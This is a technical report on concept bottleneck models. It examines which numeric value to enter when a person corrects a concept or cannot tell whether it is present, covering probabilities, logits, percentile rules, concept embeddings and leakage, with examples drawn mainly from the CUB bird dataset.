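# Choosing the value to enter for an absent or unknown concept in a concept bottleneck model

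## What a correction changes in a concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that reaches its answer in two steps. It first uses an input, such as a photograph, to predict a list of named properties that a person can understand, called concepts. It then computes its answer from that list alone. A model for identifying birds might estimate whether the bird has a black wing and whether its chest is striped, and choose a species from those estimates. A person who notices a wrong estimate can therefore overwrite it and see what the model answers instead.

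Researchers built systems of this kind to recognise faces and animals as early as 2009, but neural networks that went straight from input to answer soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) returned to the design with modern networks. Its models matched ordinary networks at grading knee x-rays, and the best of them came close at identifying birds. The paper also added a study of corrections. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can fix that one entry and get a new grade without retraining the model. The literature has grown quickly since then, and *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 works on such models, over 80% of which deal only with images.

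### Overwriting an entry

Let x be the input and c = (c₁, …, cₖ) the true values of its k concepts, where cⱼ is 1 if concept j is present and 0 if it is absent. The model's concept predictor g maps the input to predicted values ĉ = g(x), and its task predictor f maps those values to an answer ŷ = f(ĉ). Most models use a continuous number for each ĉⱼ, typically between 0 and 1. Knab and colleagues describe the usual interpretation, in which values near 0 indicate absence, values near 1 indicate presence, and values in between capture uncertainty or partial presence. Some models instead pass the task predictor a logit, an unbounded score that a sigmoid function turns into a probability. Others round each predicted value to 0 or 1 before passing it to the task predictor.

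An intervention overwrites one or more entries of ĉ at test time and recomputes the answer. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) write S for the set of concepts that the person corrects. The new vector c̃ holds the corrected values for the concepts in S and the model's own predictions for all the others, and the new answer is f(c̃). In their notation, the corrected value is the true value cⱼ. This report uses a separate symbol, vⱼ, for the number that the intervention writes, because the person knows a fact about the bird and somebody has to choose the number that represents it for the task predictor.

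The value entered for a concept matters even in the simplest case, a linear task predictor, which Koh and colleagues used for birds. It scores each species by multiplying every concept value by a weight and adding up the results. Changing entry j from ĉⱼ to vⱼ therefore changes a species' score by its weight for that concept times (vⱼ − ĉⱼ). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weight from "black wing" to Black Tern is 2 and that the model has predicted 0.7 for the concept. Entering 1 raises the Black Tern's score by 0.6, entering 0.5 lowers it by 0.4, and entering 0 lowers it by 1.4. Only 0.7 leaves it unchanged. Every other species' score also changes according to its own weight for black wings, and the model predicts the species with the highest resulting score.

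In the standard model, an intervention changes only the entries in S. Black crowns and black throats tend to occur together in birds, so a confirmed black crown is evidence of a black throat, but the model's estimate for the throat does not change. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, counts this among the main limitations of the design and proposes a model in which a correction also updates the remaining concepts.

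An intervention changes the model's estimate of a concept, not the concept's true value. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with swelling and arthritis. Swelling may be a good sign of arthritis even if it does not cause it, so correcting a wrong estimate of swelling can improve the predicted arthritis grade.

### What the task predictor receives during training

The task predictor learns its weights from examples, so the effect of a given concept value on its prediction depends on what those examples contained. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the concept predictor and the task predictor.

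- In **independent** training, the two parts learn separately. The task predictor receives the true concept labels, which in the bird task are zeros and ones.
- In **sequential** training, the concept predictor learns first. The task predictor then receives the finished concept predictor's outputs for the training images.
- In **joint** training, both parts learn at once, by minimising the error on the answer plus a weight λ times the error on the concepts. The task predictor receives the outputs of a concept predictor that is itself still changing, partly to suit the task.

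In Koh and colleagues' standard sequential and joint models for the bird task, the task predictor takes logits as input. It is trained on values like −3.1 or 4.6, so a person's 0 or 1 is on a different scale. Koh and colleagues therefore entered percentiles of the training logits instead. Shin and colleagues also trained a joint version that passes probabilities. With independent training, the task predictor learns only from 0s and 1s, but at test time it still receives the concept predictor's estimates for every uncorrected concept.

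### The bird photographs

Much of the evidence on interventions comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species from the image site Flickr and paid crowdworkers to describe them. The descriptions use 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, most of them about the colour, pattern or shape of one body part. Belly colour alone has 15 options. Workers also marked the position of 15 body parts in each photograph and whether each part was visible. Often some part was not visible, because birds fly, swim and perch behind branches.

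The groups matter for interventions because one look at the bird can determine the values of several concepts. Koh and colleagues assume that a person asked about the wing gives its colour in a single answer. If the answer is "black", "black wing" is marked present and the other wing colours absent, unless the wing has more than one colour. If the person cannot see the wing, every wing-colour concept is uncertain, as are those for wing shape and wing pattern.

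In the original data, each attribute label has one field for whether the worker marked the attribute as present and another for how certain the worker was, according to the README file of *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. A separate file records the visibility of each part. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes the certainty score as running from 1, for an attribute that the worker could not observe, to 4, for one that is definitely there or definitely not. The files therefore distinguish a wing that is not black from a wing that nobody could see, whereas the concept vector c has one number for both.

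Most research uses class-level labels, a processed version of these labels that is identical for all training images of a species and so departs further from the individual photograph. The workers were not bird experts, and each attribute label came from a single worker, so one might call a belly red where another would call it rufous. To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wing", including a crow whose wings are out of the frame. They then dropped concepts present in fewer than 10 species after the vote, which left 112.

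Class-level labels give every photograph of a species the same concept values, so under independent training the task predictor learns from thousands of photographs but at most 200 different concept vectors. Saralajew and colleagues compared these labels with what the workers had recorded for each photograph and found that the two agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels of which the workers were most certain raised this to about 84%, so workers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreement. In roughly two thirds of the disagreements, a worker saw the concept in the photograph but the vote for the species had marked it absent, as happens when a minority of a species has different plumage. In the rest, the species label marks a concept as present that the worker did not record, often because the part was hard to see. Wing and tail concepts are particularly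 often not visible.

This affects what "true value" means in published experiments. To simulate a person correcting the model, Koh and colleagues used an oracle that always returns the right value, which for CUB was the class-level label. That label records what is typical of the species, whereas a person would enter what they saw in the photograph. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are optimistic for this reason, and because real people make mistakes.

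### Present, absent, cannot tell, not asked

For any one concept, a session with a person can end in four ways: the person says it is present, says it is absent, looks and cannot tell, or is never asked, because most sessions will stop after a few of the 112 concepts.

The same distinctions apply to chest x-rays as well as birds. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) worked with CheXpert, a large x-ray dataset whose labels are positive, negative, uncertain or unknown. They object to the usual assumption that the human is an oracle, always certain and always correct. They point out that even an expert may be unable to supply the true value when something blocks the view.

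Suppose a branch hides the wing of a photographed Black Tern, and the other visible features leave two species equally likely, the Black Tern and a paler bird. In this example, again with invented figures, 90% of Black Terns have black wings, against 10% of the paler species. If a person who could see the wing answered "present" for black wings, the probability of Black Tern would rise from 50% to 90%. "Absent" would lower it to 10%. "Cannot tell" should leave it at 50%, because a branch is equally likely to hide either bird's wing. (If one species spent more time behind branches, the hidden wing would itself be a clue, but about behaviour rather than colour.) Entering "absent" when the person cannot tell would wrongly treat the hidden wing as evidence for the paler species.

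Substituting 0 for unknown concepts looks even odder across a whole concept group. If the person cannot see the wing and the intervention sets every wing colour to 0, the vector describes a bird whose wings have none of the listed colours.

A model with one number per concept has no obvious value for "cannot tell". The two ends of the scale are already used for "absent" and "present". In a model that passes probabilities, a middle value already stands for the concept predictor's own uncertainty or for a concept that is partly present, and a task predictor trained only on zeros and ones has no training examples with middle values. Knab and colleagues point out that zero is also ambiguous in a model with one number per concept. It can stand for weak evidence of the concept, explicit evidence against it, or an unknown status, so an intervention that sets a concept to zero could mean any of the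 three.

User interfaces can also lack a way to mark a concept as unknown. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked participants to tell two species of sparrow apart with help from a model that used six concepts. The screen showed each concept as a box, blue if the model had detected it and grey if it had not, and some participants could change the boxes. The boxes had no third colour for a feature that a participant could not make out, such as the bird's chest.

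"Not asked" can cause errors earlier, in the data, even though it seems the easiest of the four to handle because the model's prediction ĉⱼ stays unchanged. In the knee x-ray study, radiologists scored most of the detailed features only for patients who had shown signs of arthritis in at least one knee. Koh and colleagues, following earlier work, entered zeros for everyone else, assuming that an unexamined feature was absent. The concepts could then no longer separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so they had to merge the two grades.

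Treating "cannot tell" as "not asked" keeps the model's prediction, so the person's reply has no effect. The prediction may still be good when the wing is hidden, since the rest of the bird may indicate what the wing looks like and the concept predictor may have learned the connection. But the person has established that the wing is not in the picture, so the prediction must be based on something else. Saralajew and colleagues found that models trained on class-level labels often score wing, body and tail concepts from the bird's head, which is highly distinctive of the species. A kept prediction of "black wing" may then be little more than a guess at the species.

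Koh and colleagues describe both treatments in the same paper. In the main text, they replace a concept only if it is visible in the photograph, in effect treating hidden concepts as "not asked". In the appendix, they write that concepts on hidden parts get a corrected value of 0 whatever the species label, which effectively marks them "absent". Shin and colleagues later found that the appendix's practice increases errors.

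When a person marks a concept "present" or "absent", their meaning is clear, but it has to be expressed on the scale that the task predictor learned from. When they answer "cannot tell", it is also unclear what the entry should mean. The candidates include zero, one half, a typical value such as the training average, the person's own estimate of the probability, and the model's unchanged prediction. Another option is to average the model's answers across the concept's possible values instead of entering a single number. Which of these should an intervention use, and does the choice depend on how the model was built?

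## Writing "present" or "absent" into probabilities, logits and vectors

The number that records a concept as absent depends on the scale of the task predictor's inputs. If a person reports that a bird's wing is not black and the predictor takes probabilities, the right entry is zero, which means that the concept is certainly absent. On the logit scale, zero means a probability of one half, because the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) equals ½ at z = 0. Some models use standardized scores, which give an image's distance from the training average in standard deviations, so zero means an average image.

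In a linear task predictor, entering 0 for "black wing" removes the concept's contribution from every species' score. This leaves the score of a bird without black wings if the model uses probabilities, but of a bird whose wings are as likely to be black as not if it uses logits. Suppose a logit model has predicted −3 for "black wing", a probability of about 5%, and a person agrees that the wing is not black. Entering 0 would raise the probability to 50%, so the person's agreement would count as evidence for black wings.

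### Probabilities and standardized scores

In a model that passes probabilities, a concept known to be present is entered as 1 and one known to be absent as 0. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a set of synthetic tests for concept bottleneck models, points out that a task predictor trained on true concept labels learned from exactly these values. In a joint model that passes probabilities, the sigmoid approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them, so a correction is at the edge of the range the predictor saw in training. Models that pass only zeros and ones need no conversion.

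Standardizing concept values changes the numbers that stand for "absent" and "present". Koh and colleagues rescaled their knee x-ray features to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one in the training set, so a feature that the radiologist had recorded as 0 became a negative number. For a yes-or-no concept present in a share π of the training images, "absent" becomes −√(π/(1 − π)) and "present" becomes √((1 − π)/π). At a prevalence of 50% these are −1 and 1. At 10% they are about −0.33 and 3, so zero is much closer to "absent" than to "present", though it still means neither.

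The problem is harder in label-free models, which have no concept labels to rescale. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) starts from an existing image network and an automatically generated list of concepts, and trains a layer to score each image on each concept. The training signal comes from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a phrase. Park notes that the final layer takes standardized scores, so a correction has to replace one continuous score with another. Because the scores are standardized, entering zero is the same as entering the training mean. "Absent" requires a number below zero, but without labels there is no way to tell from the training data how far below.

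A below-average score does not always mean that the concept is absent. Park explains predictions by marking a concept "NOT" when its probability is below its training average, as with a black bill given a probability of 20% in one photograph of a Rose-breasted Grosbeak. A rare concept can also score above average when it is probably absent. For example, if a crest appears in 5% of training images and the model gives it a probability of 15%, the bird probably has no crest.

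*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests several ways of editing such continuous scores, on the ImageNet photo collection and on CUB. One method keeps the scores of concepts labelled as present and sets all others to zero. On a standardized scale, zero would mean an average score rather than an absent concept. Another method adds a fixed amount to the score of each concept labelled as present and leaves the other scores unchanged. The amount is 0.5, 1 or 2 times the 90th percentile of the positive scores.

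### Logits and the percentile rule

In a logit model, a probability p can be entered as the logit ln(p/(1 − p)), the inverse of the sigmoid. This is 2.9 for 95%, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. But "present" at 100% becomes infinity and "absent" at 0% becomes minus infinity, and a linear task predictor cannot use either value. A single infinite entry would outweigh every other concept, and two with opposite effects on a species would leave its score undefined.

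Entering a probability just short of certainty keeps the logit finite, but the exact probability chosen then matters. If the weight from "black wing" to Black Tern is 2, raising the probability from 99% to 99.9% adds about 4.6 to the species' score in a model that uses logits, but less than 0.02 in one that uses probabilities.

Koh and colleagues instead took the values from the model's logits over the training images. For each concept, they entered the 95th percentile for "present" and the 5th for "absent". *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) adopts the same rule, explaining that it avoids values outside the range the model produced in training. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use these percentiles even for concepts that the task predictor reads as probabilities, where they could have entered 0 and 1.

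Koh and colleagues called the percentiles ad hoc. On the bird task, corrections helped their logit models less than they helped the independently trained model, and the researchers suspected that the percentiles were part of the reason. To test this, they trained another joint model with the same weight on concept errors but with a task predictor that read probabilities, so a correction could be a plain 0 or 1. Corrections worked better in this model, but before any correction it misclassified 22.4% of the test photographs, compared with 19.9% for the joint model with logits. The researchers tentatively suggested that the sigmoid squashes the values and makes training harder.

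The comparison does not show whether the percentiles caused the problem, because the two models also differed in whether the task predictor received logits or probabilities. A predictor given logits can learn to distinguish 5 from 9, a difference that a correction would erase. As probabilities, these values are 0.993 and 0.9999, so close that the predictor is less able to depend on the difference. Separating the two explanations requires trying several intervention values on one trained model.

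### Why the percentiles depend on how common a concept is

How strongly the 95th percentile represents "present" depends on the concept's prevalence. The following derivation assumes that the concept predictor separates the training images perfectly, so every image with the concept has a higher logit than every image without it. If a share π of the images has the concept, and π is more than 5%, the 5% of logits above the 95th percentile all belong to images with the concept and make up 0.05/π of that group's logits. At 20% prevalence that is a quarter, so the 95th percentile of all logits is the 75th percentile among the images with the concept.

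| Prevalence of the concept | The value entered for "present" (95th percentile of all logits) | The value entered for "absent" (5th percentile of all logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90th percentile of images with the concept | 10th percentile of images without it |
| 20% | 75th percentile of images with the concept | 6th percentile of images without it |
| 10% | median of images with the concept | 6th percentile of images without it |
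| 5% | border between images with and without it | 5th percentile of images without it |
| 2% | 97th percentile of images *without* the concept | 5th percentile of images without it |

When 2% of images have the concept, the rule enters a logit typical of a bird that lacks the concept but looks somewhat like one that has it. Mistakes by real concept predictors reduce this effect. When some images without the concept score highly, they take up part of the top 5%, and the percentile moves further up among the images that have it. Koh and colleagues also weighted the concept loss to compensate for rare concepts. That can raise the logits of images with the concept, but if the predictor separates the two groups perfectly, it cannot change how many images lie above the percentile.

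The lower rows of the table matter for the bird data, where a concept may be present in only 10 of 200 species. If each species has the same number of photographs, that is a prevalence of 5%, exactly at the border. The average ratio of present to absent is about 1 to 9, which matches the 10% row. At that prevalence, half of the training birds that have the concept already have a logit above the value entered for "present". If a person confirms a black wing that the model has detected very confidently, this can therefore lower the logit and weaken the evidence.

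The value entered for "absent", by contrast, is lower than about 94% of the logits for birds without the concept, so it overstates an ordinary absence. After all 112 concepts are corrected, a bird with 11 of them would have 101 entries near the bottom of their ranges. Each of these values occurs in training, but probably no training image has all of them at once.

Taking percentiles separately within each state avoids the dependence on prevalence. For example, the value for "present" can be the median logit of the training images that have the concept, and the value for "absent" the median of those that lack it. The median gives the task predictor a typical value for each state, while the 95th percentile of the images with the concept would give a strong but unusual one. Entering the median for "present" would still lower any logit already above it, unless the rule leaves such logits unchanged.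 With class-level labels, photographs in which the body part is hidden could lower the median for "present", but CUB records visibility, so these photographs can be excluded.

### Several values tried on the same models

Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran the kind of comparison that Koh and colleagues' test left open. On CUB, they corrected concepts in the same trained models with near-certain values, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, and with the 5th and 95th percentiles of the model's predictions. They scored each option by the area under the accuracy curve as corrections accumulate, scaled between 0 and 1.

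The choice made little difference for the ordinary model. When the most uncertain concepts were corrected first, the model scored 0.955 with full certainty, 0.955 with the percentiles and 0.951 with the softened probabilities. But this model samples zeros and ones from its concept probabilities and passes those to the task predictor, so entering 0.97 instead of 1 changes only an occasional sample. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence about a task predictor that takes the logits as input.

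The entered logit has more influence in their stochastic models, which use it to update the concepts the person did not correct. In one version, trained with random corrections, near-certain values scored 0.971 and percentiles scored 0.904. When the person corrected concepts in random order, the gap was wider, with near-certain values at 0.885 and percentiles at 0.780. Percentiles may have done so badly because the corrections during training used near-certain values, although low "present" values for rare concepts could have contributed. In the corresponding model trained without corrections, percentiles trailed by less than 0.002 when the person corrected uncertain concepts first and by 0.026 in random order.

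Softening can also lower the score. In a stochastic model trained from scratch with one set of concept correlations for all images, entering 0.05 and 0.95 scored 0.839, against 0.909 for near-certain values, when concepts were set in random order. Hoffmann and colleagues also tested a fourth rule, which picks logits from a confidence region, and found that no rule was best in every case. They recommend comparing the options on the data and model being used.

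### Bayes' rule and a value fixed before training

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, object to inverting the sigmoid at all. The sigmoid answers one question: given this logit, how probable is the concept? An intervention needs the answer to the reverse question: given that the concept is present, which logits occur? By Bayes' rule, the probability of a logit z given the concept c is

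p(z | c) = p(c | z) p(z) / p(c),

where p(z), the prior, is how often each logit occurs. Inverting the sigmoid ignores the prior.

The logit at which a concept is most probable can differ from the logit that is most common when the concept is present. Suppose a model produces only three logits for "black wing": −4 for 89% of images, 2 for 10% and 8 for 1%. The corresponding probabilities of a black wing are about 2%, 88% and almost 100%. A black wing is therefore most probable at a logit of 8, but among the birds that have black wings, 77% have a logit of 2, 14% have −4 and only 9% have 8. In the training data of a task predictor trained on these logits, a black wing usually appears as a 2.

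The objection applies fully to the exact inverse, but less simply to percentiles. Koh and colleagues' rule uses the observed distribution of logits, but it pools images with and without the concept, so it does not give p(z | c) either. Almudévar and colleagues say that the prior is unknown and hard to estimate. For a single concept with labelled training images, though, the logits of the images that have it are a direct sample from p(z | c), and percentiles within each state summarise that sample. Percentiles cannot fix the second defect that Almudévar and colleagues identify, which is that a logit may also carry information about the image unrelated to its concept, and any fixed value erases that information.

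Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, sets the intervention values before training and trains the concept predictor to produce them. The target score for a yes-or-no concept is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The method section and the training algorithm fix these targets, although an appendix describes the map from concepts to targets as a small neural network. Training minimises the usual errors on the answer and the concepts, plus a weight γ times the squared distance between each concept's score and its target. This penalty discourages the score from varying with anything except the concept. Correcting a concept then means entering 3 or −3, however rare the concept is.

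In this design, the meaning of 0 depends on the type of concept. For a yes-or-no concept, 0 is midway between the two targets, and an image equally likely to have or lack the concept would score exactly 0 if the squared penalty alone determined the score. If a concept has several mutually exclusive options, such as a single wing colour, the model can treat it as one concept with several entries. The target is then 3 for the true option and 0 for each of the others, so 0 means that the option does not apply.

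Almudévar and colleagues tested corrections on CUB, the animal photographs of AwA2, and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They withheld some of the available concepts to make it useful for the models to encode extra information in the scores. With the percentile rule, correcting many concepts in ordinary models sometimes increased the error. Minimal models with a low or medium γ improved most, especially before every concept had been corrected, and clearly beat models that pass only binary concepts to the task predictor. A higher γ brought larger gains when many concepts were corrected but made little difference when few were. All methods performed almost equally well on AwA2, where little extra information had entered any model's scores. The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of values.

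Almudévar and colleagues attribute the ordinary models' errors to the extra information. But their minimal models differ from the ordinary ones in both the scores learned and the values entered, so part of the gain could come from better-matched values for "present" and "absent".

The penalty can reduce accuracy before any correction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the three photo datasets and two artificial image datasets, MPI3D and Shapes3D.

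| Dataset | Ordinary model | Minimal model, low γ | Medium γ | High γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 77.6 | 78.3 | 77.4 | 73.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.8 | 70.5 |
| AwA2 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 88.7 |
| MPI3D | 99.9 | 92.7 | 46.0 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 100.0 | 100.0 | 32.2 | 30.1 |

The collapse on the artificial images is less alarming than it looks because the lost accuracy depended on information outside the concepts. In MPI3D the task is to name an object's shape, but the researchers arranged the data so that the answer also depends on the object's horizontal position, which they left out of the concepts. The ordinary model reached 99.9% by carrying information about position in its concept scores. Those scores removed 28% of the total uncertainty about position, in addition to what the true concepts removed. A high γ reduced this extra information to zero, and accuracy fell to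 about what the concepts alone could support. Correcting concepts on these two datasets changed little, since the concepts provide little information about the answer.

On the bird photographs, a low or medium γ gave the strongest corrections with almost no loss of accuracy. Even a high γ lowered concept accuracy only from 96.3% to 95.8%. On all five datasets, the scores matched the concept labels more closely than an ordinary model's did. However, the method adds another setting to tune, and the model has to be trained this way from the start.

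### Vectors

In a concept embedding model, the task predictor reads a whole vector for each concept, which leaves room for detail that a single number cannot hold. The model computes two vectors from the image for each concept j, one for "present" (e⁺ⱼ) and one for "absent" (e⁻ⱼ). It also predicts a probability pⱼ that the concept is present, and mixes the vectors accordingly:

eⱼ = pⱼ e⁺ⱼ + (1 − pⱼ) e⁻ⱼ.

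An intervention overwrites the mixing weight pⱼ, and the task predictor receives only the resulting vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "present" is the vector (2, 1), "absent" is (−1, 3) and the model predicts pⱼ = 0.7, which gives the mixture (1.1, 1.6). If a person marks the concept as present, the weight becomes 1 and the task predictor receives (2, 1). Marking it as absent sets the weight to 0, so the task predictor receives (−1, 3). Writing zeros into the vector would be a mistake, because (0, 0) is neither of the two vectors and may not resemble anything the task predictor received in training.

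*Learning to Receive Help* extends this formula to single numbers. The two vectors become the 95th and 5th percentiles of the training logits in a logit model, and 1 and 0 in a model that reads probabilities. In each case, the person's answer selects one of two prepared values. But the embedding model prepares these values separately for each image, so "black wing: present" puts different numbers into the model for two different birds.

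*Concept Embedding Models* (2022), which introduced the design, reports that such models respond strongly to corrections of randomly chosen concepts. Hybrid models, which keep one number per concept and pass additional unlabelled values alongside, were accurate without corrections but less accurate than even ordinary concept bottleneck models after several corrections. Correcting a concept in a hybrid model leaves the additional values unchanged, whereas setting the mixing weight replaces the concept's whole vector. The method depends on training that makes the two vectors usefully different, because switching between nearly identical vectors would change little.

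Vectors that depend on the image can also bring its defects into a corrected entry. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, added speckled noise to test photographs and then corrected the concepts. Once all concepts were correct, an ordinary model that predicts from concept probabilities was equally accurate on noisy and clean photographs, because each correction enters a constant that doesn't depend on the image. The concept embedding model remained significantly less accurate on the noisy photographs. Its mixing weights were all correct, but they selected vectors that the model had computed from the noisy images.

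Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' model, MixCEM, splits each vector into a part shared by all images and a part computed from the individual image. It shrinks the second part when the concept prediction is uncertain, as predictions for noisy images tend to be. A correction still sets the mixing weight to 1 or 0, but for noisy images the vector it selects is closer to a constant. On a version of AwA2 with only 10% of its concepts, accuracy after corrections on noisy images was up to about 48% higher than with the concept embedding model. On clean CUB photographs without corrections, the two models had nearly the same accuracy, at 76.5% and 76.7%.

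## Why a true value can make the answer worse: soft and hard concepts

Entering a true value on the right scale can still make the answer worse. The risk is greater with soft concepts, which reach the task predictor as probabilities or scores, than with hard concepts, which reach it only as 0 or 1. A task predictor trained on soft values can learn from differences that have nothing to do with whether the concept is present, and correcting a value to exactly 1 erases those differences.

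### What a task predictor can learn from 0.83 and 0.97

Suppose a model has to distinguish American Crows from Black Terns, and its only concept is "black wing". Both species have black wings, so the true value is 1 in every photograph and cannot distinguish them. Suppose also that joint training has led the concept predictor to output a value ĉ of 0.97 for crows and 0.83 for terns. The task predictor can then use 0.90 as a threshold. If it computes the probability of a crow as the sigmoid of 20 × (ĉ − 0.90), it gets 80% for the crow photographs and 20% for the terns.

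Now a person looks at a tern and confirms that its wing is black. The intervention replaces the predicted value of 0.83 with 1, and the probability of a crow jumps from 20% to 88%. The model had already predicted both the concept and the species correctly. Overwriting the 0.83 removed the only evidence of the species, and the new value was higher than any in the training data and fell on the crow side of the decision boundary.

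Entering a different number would fix only part of this. If the two species are equally common, the average prediction for black-winged birds is 0.90, and entering that gives each species 50%. That is better than giving the wrong species 88%, but worse than leaving the 0.83 unchanged. No fixed value for "present" can restore the lost evidence, because it would be the same for crows and terns.

This extra information is called leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) define it in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks if its predicted value has more mutual information with the answer, or with another concept, than its true label has. In their example, the answer is "yes" if at least one of two artificial concepts is present. When joint training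 put little weight on concept errors (λ = 0.01), the predicted values for the first concept resembled the answer more than the concept itself.

Joint training encourages leakage because small shifts in the concept probabilities can greatly lower the error on the answer while barely raising the concept error. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model that rates "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and "tail" slightly above "fur" for dogs, so that comparing the two probabilities identifies the animal.

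True values can also make the answer worse when nothing has leaked. Suppose an underconfident concept predictor outputs 0.6 for every bird with black wings and 0.4 for every other bird, and that 90% of the black-winged birds belong to one species. To output 90% from an input of 0.6, the task predictor has to learn a steep weight, such as 22 × (ĉ − 0.5) before the sigmoid. Entering the true value, 1, then gives more than 99.99%. The answer moves in the right direction but much too far, and this one correction could outweigh several other concepts. Entering 0.6, a typical value for "present", would give the correct 90%.

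### Training on predicted concepts and on true ones

Koh and colleagues' knee x-ray study shows how the training mode affects corrections when no logits are involved. The model predicts ten clinical features as numbers, so a correction can directly replace a prediction with the radiologist's value. The researchers corrected the features in a fixed order and measured the error on the arthritis grade, which runs from 0 to 3. Corrections generally helped, and two of them reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

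With all ten features replaced, the independently trained model had the lowest error. With none replaced, its error was slightly higher than the others', at 0.435 against 0.418 for both sequential and joint training, though it varied by more than that difference between training runs. Koh and colleagues attribute the reversal to the values each task predictor was trained on. The independent model's predictor was trained on true values, so its inputs are unfamiliar before any correction and familiar after all ten. The opposite is true of the sequential and joint models, whose predictors were trained on predicted values.

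The researchers also trained a joint model that put very little weight on concept errors (λ = 0.01, compared with 1 in the main joint model). Its error rose slightly when true concept values replaced its predicted ones. Its predicted values were less well aligned with the real features, as one would expect if training had mostly adjusted them to improve the answer.

Besides training mode, the task predictor's architecture affected how much corrections helped. Koh and colleagues found that replacing a small neural network with a single linear layer made corrections less helpful, even in the independent model, but they could not explain why.

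Havasi and colleagues found a sharper decline in soft models on the bird photographs and on hospital records, where the task was to compute a warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". They corrected concepts by setting probabilities to 0 or 1 rather than to percentiles. As they corrected more groups of concepts, the accuracy of the sequential and joint models soon fell, while independently trained soft models and hard models improved. They estimated that the concepts in both datasets captured all the information in the input that was relevant to the answer, so missing concepts do not explain the decline.

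Shin and colleagues also found that, on the bird photographs, corrections generally worked best after independent training. The contrast between training modes was greater on SkinCon, a collection of 3,230 photographs of skin conditions, where the models used 22 concepts to judge whether a condition was benign or malignant. Under sequential training and joint training, with logits or with probabilities, corrections raised the average error, whichever concepts were corrected first. For the joint models, the researchers tried four weights on the concept errors, from 0.01 to 5, and none prevented this.

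Shin and colleagues suspect that the skin concepts contain too little information about the diagnosis, which would encourage leakage. In their main experiments, correcting every concept reduced the error to 0% on birds but left it at about 29% on skin.

### When the concepts do not determine the answer

The skin result suggests that the concept set is incomplete, meaning that the concepts alone do not determine the answer. Class-level labels usually hide this problem in the bird dataset. When Shin and colleagues trained bird models without the majority vote, correcting concepts at random or starting with the most uncertain did not reduce the error. Even when they started with the concepts that the model had got most wrong, which requires knowing the true labels in advance, the error began to rise after about ten corrections. Some of these "true" values were probably the workers' mistakes,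 but a person's corrections would contain mistakes too.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured the link between missing concepts and harmful corrections. They define intervention harm as the increase in expected task loss when true values replace the predictions for a set of concepts. Because this is an average over the data, a correction that is harmless by this measure can still make the answer worse for an individual example. They studied hybrid models, which use unlabelled values in addition to the labelled concepts. On artificial data with five labelled concepts, 84% of the possible orders of correction were harmful at some point if training had not prepared the model for corrections. On CUB, they trained models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts, and harm was greater when the set left more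 of the answer unexplained.

Verghese and colleagues suggest that a correction can give the task predictor a combination of values unlike any in its training data. In a hybrid model, the corrected concept may no longer fit the additional values. They point out that this can happen even with a complete concept set, if a person corrects one concept and leaves a related one wrong. Independent training does not fully prevent this, because a bird's partly corrected concept values may match none of the species' concept vectors that the task predictor learned from.

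Leakage does not always make corrections harmful, and removing it can greatly reduce accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) trained bird models with only 22 concepts. An independently trained model, which leaks very little, identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model with 500 additional values identified 73.3%. Corrections improved the hybrid model further, and after several it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected.

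The training loss for that hybrid model also penalised wrong answers after all concepts were corrected. Without this loss, large hybrid models and joint models with logits hardly responded to corrections when concepts were missing. Correcting a concept leaves the additional values intact, but it has little effect if training lets the task predictor rely on those values instead of the concepts.

### What rounding to 0 or 1 gains and costs

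Hard concepts remove the difference between 0.83 and 0.97 before it reaches the task predictor. Shin and colleagues tested two ways to make concepts hard. One rounds each probability to 0 or 1, with the threshold at 0.5. The other draws zeros and ones at random according to the probabilities and averages the task predictor's answers over five draws. With either method, a correction enters a 0 or 1, which the task predictor also receives for uncorrected concepts. A task predictor that learned from true labels has also trained on these values.

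Rounding does not rule out leakage if the two parts of the model learn together, because the concept predictor can still learn to output the wrong value when that helps with the answer. Parisini and colleagues call a model "hard" only if its parts learn independently, which is why they can say that hard models do not leak.

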